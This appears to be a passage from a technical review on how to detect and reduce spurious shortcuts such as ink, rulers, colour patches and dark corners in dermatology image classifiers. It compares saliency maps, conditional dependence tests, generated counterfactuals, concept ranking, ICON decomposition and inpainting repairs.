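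Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, tested how often this works when the answer is known. Before training a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they coloured 20% of the images of one digit. They repeated this for each of the ten digits. To check without maps whether each network relied on the colour, they coloured every validation image and measured how far accuracy fell from its usual 98–99%.

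The maps formed clearly separate groups for six digits. For five of these, accuracy on coloured images was below 30%, so the networks did rely on the colour. The sixth was the digit 1, where colour confused the network comparatively little. The method also missed the digit 8, whose maps did not separate even though colouring often made the network mistake other digits for an 8.

On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, clustering revealed watermarks in pictures of garbage trucks and cartons. But the most distinct group did not always reflect a shortcut. For swimming trunks, the top two groups contained pictures that did show swimming trunks, and only the third consisted of bare male torsos. A person still has to look at the groups and decide which features are spurious. A low separation score also did not guarantee that a category was free of shortcuts.

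Colour patches are a natural target for this method because they appear in nearly half of the benign ISIC images that Nauta and colleagues downloaded. But they can lie anywhere around the lesion, so two maps with a bright patch on opposite sides may be quite different when compared pixel by pixel. Anders and colleagues also clustered relevance values from the network's intermediate layers, which should respond more similarly to the same object in different places.

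*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) extends this search, using coloured plasters beside benign lesions as its example of a shortcut in dermoscopy. Its procedure starts with images whose saliency maps or internal network outputs are unusual, builds a model of the artifact from them, and uses that model to find more affected images. Repeating these steps can improve the artifact model. The maps help start the search, but much of it relies on other methods.

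A cue that always appears in the same place is easier to find. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a network that produces its own explanations, including an overall picture for each diagnosis. The researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to chest X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart, and the network's picture of that condition clearly showed the text. The text also appeared faintly in the picture for fluid in the lungs, which often accompanies an enlarged heart, although the researchers had not linked it to that diagnosis directly. The result is encouraging, but the researchers knew which cue they had added, and few artifacts in dermoscopy have such a fixed position.

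### Maps that hardly depend on the network

Some saliency maps look convincing even when the network has learned nothing useful. In 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests for this. One replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and the other trains a new network on images with shuffled labels. Both remove the learned link between images and their correct labels, so a map that hardly changes cannot have depended on that link.

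Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) report in *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* that many saliency methods produced maps that were independent of the network's weights, the labels or both, and that often looked like the output of an edge detector. Grad-CAM was one of the few methods whose maps depended on both. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) note in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that methods such as guided backpropagation, which keep only positive signals on the way back to the pixels, are insensitive to a network's later layers.

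An edge detector would produce very plausible saliency maps of skin lesions without using the classifier at all. It would trace the lesion's border, where doctors look for irregularity, as well as hairs and ruler ticks. A reader could then mistake the bright border for evidence of sound medical reasoning and the bright hairs for evidence of a shortcut.

Young and colleagues repeated the weight test on a melanoma classifier, using Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. They compared the maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Randomising the first group of layers reduced similarity by 23% for Grad-CAM and 17% for Kernel SHAP, and each further step reduced it by 2% to 7%. Both methods therefore depend on the trained weights. This dependence is a minimum requirement, since a map can change with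 the network and still highlight the wrong region.

### Equally accurate classifiers, different maps

Young and colleagues also trained 30 networks on 6,017 images from HAM10000 to distinguish melanomas from nevi. The networks had the same basic design but different training settings and samples of the images. Their AUC averaged 85% and varied little between networks.

Three networks with an identical AUC of 85% produced saliency maps that differed by an average of 20% in structural similarity (SSIM). The maps had changed by about as much when the researchers randomised the first group of layers.

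The three networks may have used different evidence, or they may have used much the same evidence and produced different maps because of unimportant differences in their weights. The first explanation has some independent support, because the 30 networks also misclassified different images. Randomness in the mapping method cannot explain the differences for Grad-CAM, which gave identical maps when the researchers ran it twice on the same network and image. Kernel SHAP relies on random sampling, and its repeated maps had an average similarity of 0.92, so chance could account for part of its variation.

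In one example, a network correctly classified an image as melanoma with a confidence of 0.999, while another classified it as a nevus with 0.996 confidence. The second network's saliency maps highlighted the image's dark corners, and Young and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to use them as a cue.

That conclusion goes further than the maps can support. In the ISIC images that the Pewton and Mikołajczyk-Bareła teams counted, dark corners were more common with cancers. A network that had learned this association should have given an image with dark corners a higher melanoma score, not a lower one. The association may be different in HAM10000, or the network may have learned something else about the corners. Painting over the corners and running the network again would help test whether they caused the mistake. If they did, the melanoma score should rise.

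### When nobody suspects the cue

Researchers who demonstrate that a map exposes a shortcut usually know about the shortcut already. The Heidelberg group, for example, had put ink on the skin before checking whether the maps highlighted it. Adebayo and colleagues tested the harder case, where a user receives a finished network without knowing what might be wrong with it.

They used X-rays of hands, which the networks sorted into five stages of bone development, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They trained networks on images in which one class carried an artificial cue: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they calculated

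S = P( network predicts class j after the cue is added | it did not predict j before )

where j is the class that carried the cue in training. They counted a network as reliant if S was above 0.85. The comparison networks had scores below 0.1 for every cue and class. This is a stronger design than judging maps by whether they look sensible, because the researchers had established what each network relied on without using the maps.

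They tested four saliency methods: the input gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. For each image with a tag, they compared the saliency map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The table gives the average structural similarity (SSIM) between the two maps for networks that relied on the tag and for those that did not.

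| Method | Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | Hand X-rays, network does not | Dog photographs, network relies on tag | Dog photographs, network does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods could highlight a tag that a network relied on, but they also highlighted the tag when the network did not rely on it. For the dog photographs, similarity to the ideal map barely distinguished the two kinds of network, and with the input gradient, the networks that did not rely on the tag matched the ideal map slightly better. Some of the similarity may come from areas that were blank in both maps, which would raise all the figures but would not help a user tell which networks relied on the tag.

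The background blur was harder to detect, with the same measure giving only 0.13 to 0.35 for networks that relied on it. The exact values are uncertain because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods detect blur poorly, and cite an earlier study that reached a similar conclusion about cues that are not plainly visible.

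They also compared maps from the two kinds of network on images with no cue, to imitate a user who hasn't looked at a tagged image. When the cue was a tag, similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 for every method except guided backpropagation, where it was 0.64 to 0.75. They treat high similarity as a sign that the user would notice nothing. On their scale, values below 0.4 mean weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ. But a map of an untagged X-ray cannot show a tag, and a difference between maps would be hard to interpret, because users normally have no clean network for comparison and Young and colleagues found that maps also differ between equally accurate classifiers.

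*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may help to detect unknown spurious cues. It proposes a common measure for different kinds of explanation, again based on networks that rely on a cue and networks that do not. Even if the explanations differ measurably between the two, a person would still have to recognise what the difference means.

Adebayo and colleagues therefore also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group saw only the network's predictions, and the other three each saw a different kind of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, a concept-based test, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious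 cues.

| Explanation | Reliant network, no warning | Reliant network, warning | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept-based test | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The median rating for a reliant network fell below 3 only when participants had a warning and saw the concept-based test. The maps helped somewhat, since participants who saw them gave the reliant networks a median of 3 and the normal ones a median of 4. But the maps made people hesitate about the faulty network rather than reject it, and a warning did not change the medians. The participants were not doctors, and dog photographs are very different from dermoscopy images, so we cannot predict from this study what a dermatologist would notice.

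### Cues that have no place

Saliency maps divide influence among pixels or regions, which suits a local cue such as a ruler but not one that affects the whole image, such as lighting. Suppose a warmer light raises a melanoma score by 0.4 and a map shares this effect equally among the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. Each pixel would receive about 0.000008. An ink mark of 500 pixels with the same total effect would receive 0.0008 per pixel, about a hundred times as much. The ink would stand out, while the light would add a faint, even tint to the map.

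In practice, the effect would probably be uneven. Warmer light changes the apparent colour of the lesion, and the network might respond mainly to that. The map would then highlight the lesion, as it should for a sound classifier, even though the lighting caused the high score. Blur has a similar effect if it removes detail inside the lesion that the network uses.

In 2020, Xinyi Du-Harpur and colleagues in London trained a network to tell melanomas from benign nevi, then looked for image changes that would mislead it. Healio's *Researchers find flaws in convolutional neural networks for melanoma diagnosis* (2020) reports that altering the colour balance or rotating the image could make the network misclassify lesions. They found similar weaknesses after retraining the network on different data, so the problem did not depend on one training set.

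In these attacks, the researchers deliberately searched for changes that would cause mistakes, so the results show that a harmful colour shift exists, but not how often one occurs in a clinic. Colour may also affect accuracy in practice. Healio reports that accuracy varied depending on whether a picture came from an iPhone, a Samsung device or a digital camera, and that Du-Harpur and colleagues think colour balance may explain part of this.

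The camera can also become a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Bissoto, Valle and Avila suspected that skin-lesion classifiers exploit invisible differences of this kind. Saliency maps would test this poorly, because no region of a photograph corresponds to the camera. A more direct test would be to change a photograph's colours or sharpness and measure how the classifier's score changes.

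### What maps are still good for

Saliency maps are useful partly because they are easy to produce. A gradient map needs one backward pass through the network, and a developer can make thousands without taking new photographs or editing old ones. Anders and colleagues point out that nobody can search millions of training images for artifacts by hand, and that such a search would not reveal which artifacts the model uses. Singh and colleagues present their comparison as a debugging tool for finding difficult cases and deciding what data to collect next. Maps can help with these tasks without proving that a classifier relies on a cue.

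Maps also reveal shortcuts reasonably well if a developer already suspects a visible cue. Adebayo and colleagues advise making maps of images that contain the cue, for the class it would favour. This would mean mapping the melanoma score for images with ink and the benign score for images with colour patches.

Young and colleagues suggest that, in the clinic, a map centred on the lesion would not justify trusting the prediction, but one centred on something irrelevant could be a reason to ignore the prediction. The first point is well founded. The second is riskier, because maps also highlighted tags that networks did not rely on. A doctor could therefore dismiss a correct melanoma warning because the map highlighted a ruler.

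For a developer, a false alarm is much less harmful than a miss. If a map wrongly highlights a ruler, the developer can remove the ruler and see that the score stays the same. But if the maps highlight nothing suspicious, the developer has no reason to run such a test, so an undetected shortcut can remain in the product. Maps are therefore more useful for identifying possible shortcuts than for ruling them out. The table shows how both mistakes can arise for the main cues in skin images.

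| Cue | What a map can show | How a map can miss it | How a map can raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ink, ruler or colour patch beside the lesion | A bright area over the artifact | The chosen images lack the artifact, or the map is for the opposite diagnosis | Sharp edges may appear bright even if the classifier ignores them |
| Dark corners | Bright corners | Black pixels get a value of zero if the baseline is black | The edge of the rim may appear bright without affecting the score |
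| Hair across the lesion | Thin lines, if the map has a value for every pixel | A coarse map merges the hair with the pigment under it | A method that acts like an edge detector traces any dark hair |
| Skin around the lesion | A bright background | The effect is spread over a large area and looks weak | The skin may contain real evidence, such as sun damage |
| Apparent size of the lesion | A bright lesion or border | The map looks like proper attention to the lesion | A bright border may reflect its irregular shape, a real sign of melanoma |
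| Colour balance, blur or camera type | At most a faint, even tint | The effect has no separate region, or appears as a bright lesion | Rescaling a faint map can turn noise into bright spots |

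## Which other tests show what a model relies on?

Adding or removing a cue is the most direct test of reliance, but some features are hard to edit. Nobody can edit a patient's age in a photograph, or make a lesion less symmetrical without changing other things about it. Editing also only tests cues that somebody already suspects. Researchers have developed other tests for these cases. Some need only the model's scores, while others need access to its internal workings, which companies rarely give.

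### Comparing lesions with the same diagnosis

A classifier that ignored colour patches would still give lower malignancy scores to ISIC images with patches, because all of those images show benign lesions. A fairer test compares lesions with the same diagnosis. If benign moles with a patch still score lower than those without one, the diagnosis cannot explain the difference.

Christian Reimers and colleagues used this idea in *Conditional Dependence Tests Reveal the Usage of ABCD Rule Features* (2021). They tested whether

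f(x) ⊥̸ X | Y

which means that the score f(x) still depends on the feature X once the diagnosis Y is known. They argue that if it does, only the classifier can have connected the two.

They ran three statistical tests on each feature and counted the feature as used if at least two were positive. The simplest was partial correlation. They subtracted the average score for each image's diagnosis from the image's score, did the same for the feature, and correlated the remainders. They then shuffled the values 1,000 times and accepted the correlation only if it was stronger than 99% of the shuffled ones. The other two tests can also detect nonlinear relationships.

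The table shows how many classifier outputs depended on each feature, based on the published results of the individual tests. The paper's text gives slightly higher totals for dermoscopic structures.

| Feature | Melanoma classifiers (9) | Seborrheic keratosis classifiers (6) | Outputs of an eight-diagnosis ensemble (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Border | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Number of colours | 3 | 0 | 3 |
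| Dermoscopic structures | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Patient's age | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Patient's sex | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Skin colour | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Colour patches | 9 | 5 | 8 |

The tests therefore suggest that the melanoma classifiers rely on two medical features, asymmetry and border, but also on age and colour patches. Agreement among all nine classifiers is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they are apparently three networks, each with three ways of combining predictions on altered copies of an image. The counts may also depend on details of the analysis, since slides from a talk on the same study give 5 of 8 for patches in the ensemble, not 8 of 8.

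Some of the features are rough substitutes for what a doctor would judge. For the border, Reimers and colleagues calculated 4πA/P², where A is the lesion's area and P is its perimeter. This value is 1 for a circle and lower for a ragged shape. Doctors using the dermoscopic ABCD rule count the border segments that end abruptly. The researchers took "skin colour" from a ten-by-ten-pixel square in the top left corner of the image, so it also reflects the lighting and the camera.

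As a check, the researchers tested features that should not matter, such as the lesion's angle in the photograph. Only 3 of these 92 tests were positive. Two concerned an image's position in the ISIC archive and may not be false positives, because images from the same source have consecutive numbers and the ensemble had trained on HAM10000, where the share of melanomas differs greatly between sources.

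The main weakness of this test is that lesions with the same diagnosis can differ in ways other than the cue being tested. Nauta and colleagues found that benign lesions photographed with a patch were easier to classify even after inpainting had removed the patch. A classifier that ignored patches could therefore still give those lesions lower scores, and the test would wrongly suggest that it relied on patches. Tests for reliance on age have the same problem, since moles in older patients may look different. The result for patches is credible mainly because adding and removing them also changes scores.

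The test also does not show how much a feature matters to a patient. However, it needs only scores, diagnoses and a measurement of the feature, so outsiders can apply it to a commercial product.

### Asking dermatologists what a generator changed

A counterfactual edit usually starts with a suspected cue. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues instead trained an image generator to change a photograph until its classification changed, then asked dermatologists what was different. The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

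They examined five classifiers:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier from 2017
- ModelDerm 2018, an academic classifier whose later version received European approval
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two smartphone apps
- SIIM-ISIC, a classifier modelled on the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition.

For each classifier, the researchers trained one generator on 20,260 dermoscopic images from ISIC and another on 889 ordinary clinical photographs. Each generator turned an image into two versions, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Each generator was trained to keep both versions realistic and close to the original, and to avoid changes that did not affect the classifier's output.

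Two dermatologists independently compared thousands of these pairs in random order, without knowing which version the classifier had called malignant. They first chose the version that looked more like melanoma, then described the differences in their own words, so they could report features the researchers had not listed in advance.

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier, and it usually shifted the prediction towards malignant, as it would a dermatologist's. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, a type it had never trained on. Three classifiers also responded to an atypical pigment network, and SIIM-ISIC responded most clearly to a blue-white veil. More colours in the lesion usually made the prediction more malignant. Reimers and colleagues had found that classifiers used colour little, but they measured only how many of six colours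 appeared in the lesion. A classifier could respond strongly to darker pigment without depending on that count.

Other differences lay outside the lesion. Brown spots on the surrounding skin pushed some classifiers towards benign predictions and others towards malignant ones. These spots can indicate age or past sun exposure, so they may be legitimate evidence, but no established guideline for diagnosing melanoma includes them. Smoother or more grooved skin texture affected Scanoma and ModelDerm. In clinical photographs, darker surrounding skin was consistently associated with malignant predictions, which could reflect skin tone, lighting or both.

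Hair was usually associated with the benign version in dermoscopic images, though it was sometimes associated with the malignant version in clinical photographs. The dermoscopic result matches the count by Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues, who found hair slightly more often in benign ISIC images. This result is more direct evidence that classifiers use hair than the hair-removal experiments provide, but it does not isolate the effect of hair, because the generator could change several features at once. In one example, ModelDerm classified a melanoma as benign, and the malignant version had less hair, a paler lesion and more redness, any of which could have caused most of the change in the classifier's output.

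DeGrave and colleagues isolated the effect of colour. The dermatologists had noticed that one image in a generated pair often had a pinker background, in up to 42% of pairs for SIIM-ISIC, so the researchers shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by a known amount and ran the classifiers again. DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign, by as much as 0.17, while Scanoma scored them as more malignant. Both effects matched the direction the dermatologists had seen in the pairs. A change in lighting or camera settings could therefore change a classification.

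The colour check measures reliance in the strict sense because it changed nothing else in the image. Most of the other findings have no such confirmation, and Rahman and colleagues found that generated edits can change other features too. How often dermatologists note a difference is also a poor measure of its influence on the score, because they may overlook a subtle change that has a large effect.

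The researchers say that the method also reveals little about features that seldom appear in the images, such as patches. Ink is rare in ISIC images too, so its absence from the main findings would be weak evidence that a classifier doesn't rely on it. The method requires access to the full model, which the developers of several other classifiers refused to provide.

### Labelling images with words

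Concept-based tests check whether a model responds to a named visual concept, such as "ink marking", instead of to particular pixels. Someone normally has to label the images for each concept by hand. MONET, which Kim and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, automates this labelling. It is a dermatology model, grounded in the medical literature, that connects images with text and can estimate how well a phrase describes a photograph. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes how the same team used MONET to audit other classifiers by looking for concepts that correlated with a classifier's outputs or mistakes.

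This audit needs only the classifier's outputs, but it relies on correlation, which can be misleading. Doctors tend to ink the lesions that worry them, so ink could appear important even if the classifier used only the lesion. Joseph Janizek and colleagues developed Visual Concept Ranking to address this problem in large multimodal models, which take text and images as input and produce text.

Their method has four steps:

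1. Choose a set of images and a long list of words, such as the 20,000 most common English words plus dermatological terms. A separate image-and-text model, OpenCLIP, gives each image a score yᵢₖ for how well word k describes image i.
2. Show each image to the multimodal model with a question about malignancy, and record the numbers aᵢ inside one of its layers. Fit a weighted sum of these numbers that predicts the word scores. The weights form a direction vₖ inside the model, such as a "tattoo" direction.
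3. Calculate how quickly the log-probability S of the answer "malignant" rises as the internal numbers move in that direction, and average over the N images: ψₖ = (1/N) · Σᵢ ∇S(aᵢ) · vₖ
4. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the images and test whether the average differs from zero. Divide the usual significance level of 0.05 by the number of words, which gives 0.0000025 for 20,000 words.

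A positive ψ means more of the concept makes "malignant" more likely. The strict threshold in step 4 accounts for the number of words, but it does not guarantee that an effect is real or large. Every resample comes from the same images, so enough repetitions can make even a tiny average statistically significant.

### A test with a known answer

Janizek and colleagues first tried the method on artificial pictures of shapes, where they could control what the model learned. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the model OpenFlamingo-4B on pictures with a reliable feature and a spurious one. The spurious feature appeared in 10% of the positive training pictures and 90% of the negative ones, so the model learned to treat it as evidence against "positive". They reversed the association in the audit pictures, where the feature appeared in 80% of the positive pictures and 20% of the negative ones.

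Visual Concept Ranking gave the correct direction of the spurious feature's effect in 92% of 60 trials. A purely correlational method, similar to the MONET audit, did so in only 18%. Guessing would give 50%, so the reversed association had systematically biased its results. Both methods almost always gave the correct direction for the reliable feature.

The experiment shows that a correlational audit can fail badly, but the researchers designed the pictures to make it fail. When the training and audit pictures had similar associations, the correlational method tended to agree slightly better with the true effects. An auditor often can't tell whether the associations are similar, because the training data are private.

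Visual Concept Ranking's scores also failed to track the true effects of a shape's vertical or horizontal position. Saliency maps are better suited to studying position, so the two methods can complement each other.

### "Tattoo" meant ink, and "hair" meant scalp

The team then studied clinical photographs from Diverse Dermatology Images, which includes a wide range of skin tones. Earlier work had found that adding example images with their diagnoses to the prompt improved the performance of GPT-4o, a commercial multimodal model, on darker skin but worsened it on lighter skin. OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct showed a similar pattern, and because it is an open model, the team could study its internal workings.

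The concepts "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin) pushed this model towards "malignant". The researchers found that the images matching these concepts most strongly showed blue and purple surgical ink rather than tattoos or bleeding. At least one of the two concepts was significant for darker skin whether or not the prompt included examples, but for lighter skin only when it did not.

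To check this, the researchers added four purple dots to pictures of skin. The dots made "malignant" more likely on darker skin with both prompts, but on lighter skin only when the prompt contained no examples. These results agreed with the concept scores. The reason is uncertain, though Janizek and colleagues suggest the examples may have contained different amounts of ink for different skin tones.

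Comparing the same pictures with and without the dots gives evidence of reliance. But the pictures came from an image generator and showed skin without lesions, so the experiment cannot show how often ink would change the classification of a real mole. It does show that a multimodal model's response to ink can depend on the prompt, so results from one prompt may not hold for another.

The concept "hair" lowered the malignancy score in OpenFlamingo-4B. The images that best matched it showed scalps, so the model might have been responding to the body part rather than to hair itself. "Neck", "collar" and "teeth" also lowered the score, and matched pictures of faces and necks. In a follow-up test, generated pictures of scalps and faces received lower malignancy scores than plain skin.

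The researchers describe this as a lower score for identical lesions on a different background, but their appendix states that the generated skin had no lesions. The result therefore shows that the background affects the score, but not how much it would change the score for a given melanoma. It also does not separate the effect of hair from that of the rest of the scalp. Shaved scalps and hairy arms would make a better test, because hair would no longer be tied to body site.

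For GPT-4o, the evidence about ink is only indirect, since two models can show similar patterns of performance for different reasons. Visual Concept Ranking can't be used on GPT-4o because it needs gradients that OpenAI does not provide, but anyone with access to the model could add ink to photographs and compare its answers with and without it.

### Auditing several artifacts together

Artifacts often occur together, so testing them one at a time can misidentify which one a classifier relies on. If it relies on ink and most inked lesions also have a ruler beside them, the ruler will seem important too. *ICON decomposition* (2026), where ICON stands for Independent Canonical Concepts, addresses this by analysing all the labelled artifacts and the diagnosis jointly.

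Rane and colleagues start with a table that records which artifacts and which diagnosis each image has, and with the outputs of one layer of the network for the same images. A statistical method called partial least squares finds the combination of labels and the combination of layer outputs that vary together most strongly. It removes these and repeats the search. The method then divides the explained variance among the original labels. When labels overlap, the one with the greatest weight in the combination receives the shared part. The result for each layer is

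Σₖ Importance(label k) + unexplained share = 1

Because the shares always add up to one, researchers can compare an artifact's share across layers. A large unexplained share may mean that the list lacks something important, or that the network represents a listed artifact in a way the method cannot capture.

The team tested the method on ISIC 2019 with the planted microscope lens described earlier, whose importance in the final output reached 43%. They also measured reliance separately by comparing each network's accuracy on test images with and without planted lenses. The difference grew from 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points as the lens became more common in the melanoma training images, so an importance of 43% does not mean that 43% of diagnoses depend on the lens.

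They also checked for false alarms by auditing a network trained on images without the lens. The audit images had an increasingly strong correlation between the lens and melanoma, up to 0.94. ICON gave the lens less than 1% importance in the last two layers every time. A linear probe, which tests whether the lens can be predicted from a layer's outputs, gave it up to 12%. The probe overstated the lens's importance because, when nearly every melanoma image has a lens, outputs that help identify melanoma also predict the lens.

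Two older methods based on concept directions also gave importance to artifacts that the network had not learned. Visual Concept Ranking uses concept directions too, so it may have the same problem. In its test with reversed associations, the model had learned to use the spurious feature, so the 92% figure does not show how often the method would wrongly flag a feature that the model does not use. Rane and colleagues did not test Visual Concept Ranking, and a direct comparison on their planted lenses would help.

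Because ICON is conservative, it could understate a serious shortcut if nearly every melanoma image in the audit has ink, since it may attribute variance to the diagnosis that comes from the ink. In the experiment that tracked the strength of the shortcut, only 10% of the melanoma images had the lens, which made the lens and the diagnosis easier to separate. An auditor should therefore use images in which the artifact and the diagnosis are only weakly related.

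The method also needs someone to label the artifacts. In simulations, its accuracy levelled off at about 250 labelled images, which is manageable for hair or rulers. For rare artifacts, the auditor would have to collect extra examples. In the 2019 dataset, for example, only 184 of more than 25,000 images are labelled as showing a plaster.

### Which tests work on a closed product?

The table compares the other tests with directly adding or removing a cue, as the Heidelberg group did with ink. A closed product here is one that returns a score but gives no access to its internal workings.

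| Test | Access to the model | What the tester supplies | Can it find an unsuspected cue? | Works on a closed product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependence | Scores | Diagnoses and a measurement of each feature | No | Yes |
| Generated counterfactuals | Full model | Many images and dermatologists' time | Yes, if the cue is common | No |
| MONET audit | Scores | Images and a list of concepts | Yes, if a listed concept matches it | Yes |
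| Visual Concept Ranking | Internal numbers and gradients | Images and a long list of words | Yes, if a word happens to match it | No |
| ICON | Internal numbers | Labels for all artifacts and diagnoses | No, but a large unexplained share is a warning | Not in full |
| Adding or removing a cue | Scores | Pairs of images that differ only in the cue | No | Yes |

A person still has to interpret the results of tests that find unsuspected cues. Someone had to look at the images to see that "tattoo" meant ink. The list of 20,000 words is long enough to turn up unexpected cues, and the computation is fast, taking Janizek and colleagues no more than about 90 seconds for 328 images on one graphics card. But no list of words will include a difference between cameras that people cannot see or name.

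An outsider could also apply a simpler version of ICON's idea to a closed product. In Rane and colleagues' simulations, ICON was clearly more accurate than ordinary regression methods inside the network, but not at the final output, where its error was 0.15, compared with 0.14 for a method that measures how much worse a regression fits when each label is left out. A hospital that had labelled its images for ink, rulers, hair and diagnosis could run such a regression on the product's scores. If the product returned only "suspicious" or "not suspicious", the hospital would need more images, because a change in score from 0.1 to 0.4 would not show.

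For a closed product, the most informative approach is to use a regression or a MONET audit to choose which cues to test, then add or remove each one and run the product again. Testing a cue that turns out not to matter takes a few extra photographs. If the audit points to ink, but inking the same moles changes their scores no more than ordinary repeat photographs do, the ink was probably just more common on lesions that already looked worse.

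## Can a model be made to ignore these cues?

Researchers have so far only partly succeeded in making skin-lesion classifiers ignore ink, rulers, colour patches and dark corners. Their methods have weakened the effect of these cues, sometimes by more than half, but most leave a measurable effect. A developer can change the input image before classification, the training images, the training objective or the trained network.

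### Why ordinary test accuracy cannot judge a repair

A classifier that stops using a shortcut may do worse on a standard test. Suppose rulers lie beside 80% of the melanomas and 20% of the benign lesions in both the training and the test images. A network that looks only for rulers is right 80% of the time. If a repair makes it classify images by the lesion instead, and it is then right 75% of the time, its test accuracy falls by 5 points. If the two percentages were swapped in the test images, the original network would be right only 20% of the time, and the repaired one would still be right 75% of the time.

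In their 2020 work on removing bias, Bissoto and colleagues divided their hand-labelled ISIC images into a "trap set", in which the seven artifacts had strong associations with the diagnosis in the training images and opposite ones in the test images. An ordinary ResNet18 did very well on its training and validation images, but its AUC on the trap test was 44.7%. An AUC below 50% means the network ranked benign lesions above melanomas more often than not, so the artifacts had misled it.

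A better score on a trap set is an improvement only if the network can still recognise melanomas elsewhere. A network that gave every lesion the same score would have an AUC of 50% on a trap set, which is higher than 44.7%. Bissoto and colleagues also tested theirs on the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy. The trap test is also far harsher than conditions in any clinic are likely to be, so it measures resistance to a strong shortcut and does not predict accuracy in practice.

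### Changing the image

The simplest remedy is to crop the artifact out. This worked well for the marketed device tested in Heidelberg, which flagged only 3 of 107 nevi after the researchers cropped out the ink. But *Skin Deep Unlearning* points out that cropping by hand is slow and expensive, because an experienced dermatologist has to do it to avoid losing important information. An automatic crop can cut off part of a lesion that is off-centre or fills the frame.

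Segmentation is more precise, because software outlines the lesion and removes everything outside the outline. Bissoto and colleagues replaced the background of each image with the average of the training images. On the trap test, this raised the ResNet18's AUC from 44.7% to 62.4%, the largest gain from any repair they tried on that network. On the Atlas, the AUC fell from 72.2% to 70.5%, a difference small enough that the choice of training images could explain it.

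Segmentation can't remove hair, gel bubbles or a ruler lying across the lesion, and hair-removal software has brought no clear gain. Artifacts can also cause the segmentation software to cut away part of the lesion or leave some ink in. A classifier trained on cut-out lesions might even learn features of the software's outlines, such as their smoothness, and do worse on outlines drawn another way. Removing the skin around the lesion to get rid of a ruler also removes any sun damage there.

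Bissoto and colleagues conclude that changing pixels is not enough and that researchers should remove the bias from the network's internal features. Their results support the first claim better than the second, because the method they applied to the internal features did worse on the trap test than replacing the background.

Dark corners lie at the edge of the image, so software can paint over them without touching most lesions. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2024), in *Dermoscopic dark corner artifacts removal*, trained a network on 5,512 images without dark corners and tested it on 4,124 images with dark corners, half of them melanomas. They repeated the test after filling in the corners with two standard inpainting algorithms, Navier-Stokes and Telea. They also trained two networks on images with artificial dark corners. The table gives the results for the 846 test images with large dark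 corners.

| Repair | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1% | 58% |
| Corners inpainted (Navier-Stokes) | 81% | 43% | 67% |
| Corners inpainted (Telea) | 72% | 50% | 68% |
| Trained with hard-edged artificial corners | 96% | 13% | 62% |
| Trained with soft-edged artificial corners | 39% | 80% | 63% |

Without inpainting, the network classified almost every lesion as melanoma. With Telea inpainting, it correctly classified about 212 of the 423 non-melanomas instead of about 4, but it missed about 118 melanomas instead of about 4. The AUC rose by 10 points, so the network got better at separating the two groups, which a general lowering of scores would not explain. For small corners, inpainting brought no improvement (the AUC went from 63% to 62%).

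The network in the first row of the table was trained on images without dark corners, so it could not have learned to associate them with melanoma, but it still treated them as a sign of it. Pewton and colleagues suggest that this is because melanomas are often dark brown or black. Whatever the reason, a network trained without an artifact has no chance to learn that the artifact is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

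### Changing the training data

The argument for adding artifacts to the training images instead of removing them is that this can stop them from predicting the diagnosis. If melanomas and benign lesions have dark corners equally often, the corners no longer help to lower the loss, so the network is less likely to rely on them.

The artificial corners had to look real for this to work. Pewton and colleagues made a hard-edged version with a plain black mask and a soft-edged version with a blurred boundary, so that the skin faded into black as it does under a real lens. With large corners, the network trained on hard edges correctly classified only 13% of the benign lesions in the test, while the one trained on soft edges correctly classified 80%.

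But the second network also missed 61% of the melanomas. Its AUC was only 5 points higher than with no repair, so most of the change came from lower scores for all lesions. A lower threshold would catch some of the missed melanomas but also cause more false alarms. Neither network would be usable in a clinic on images with large corners, though inpainting gave the better ranking.

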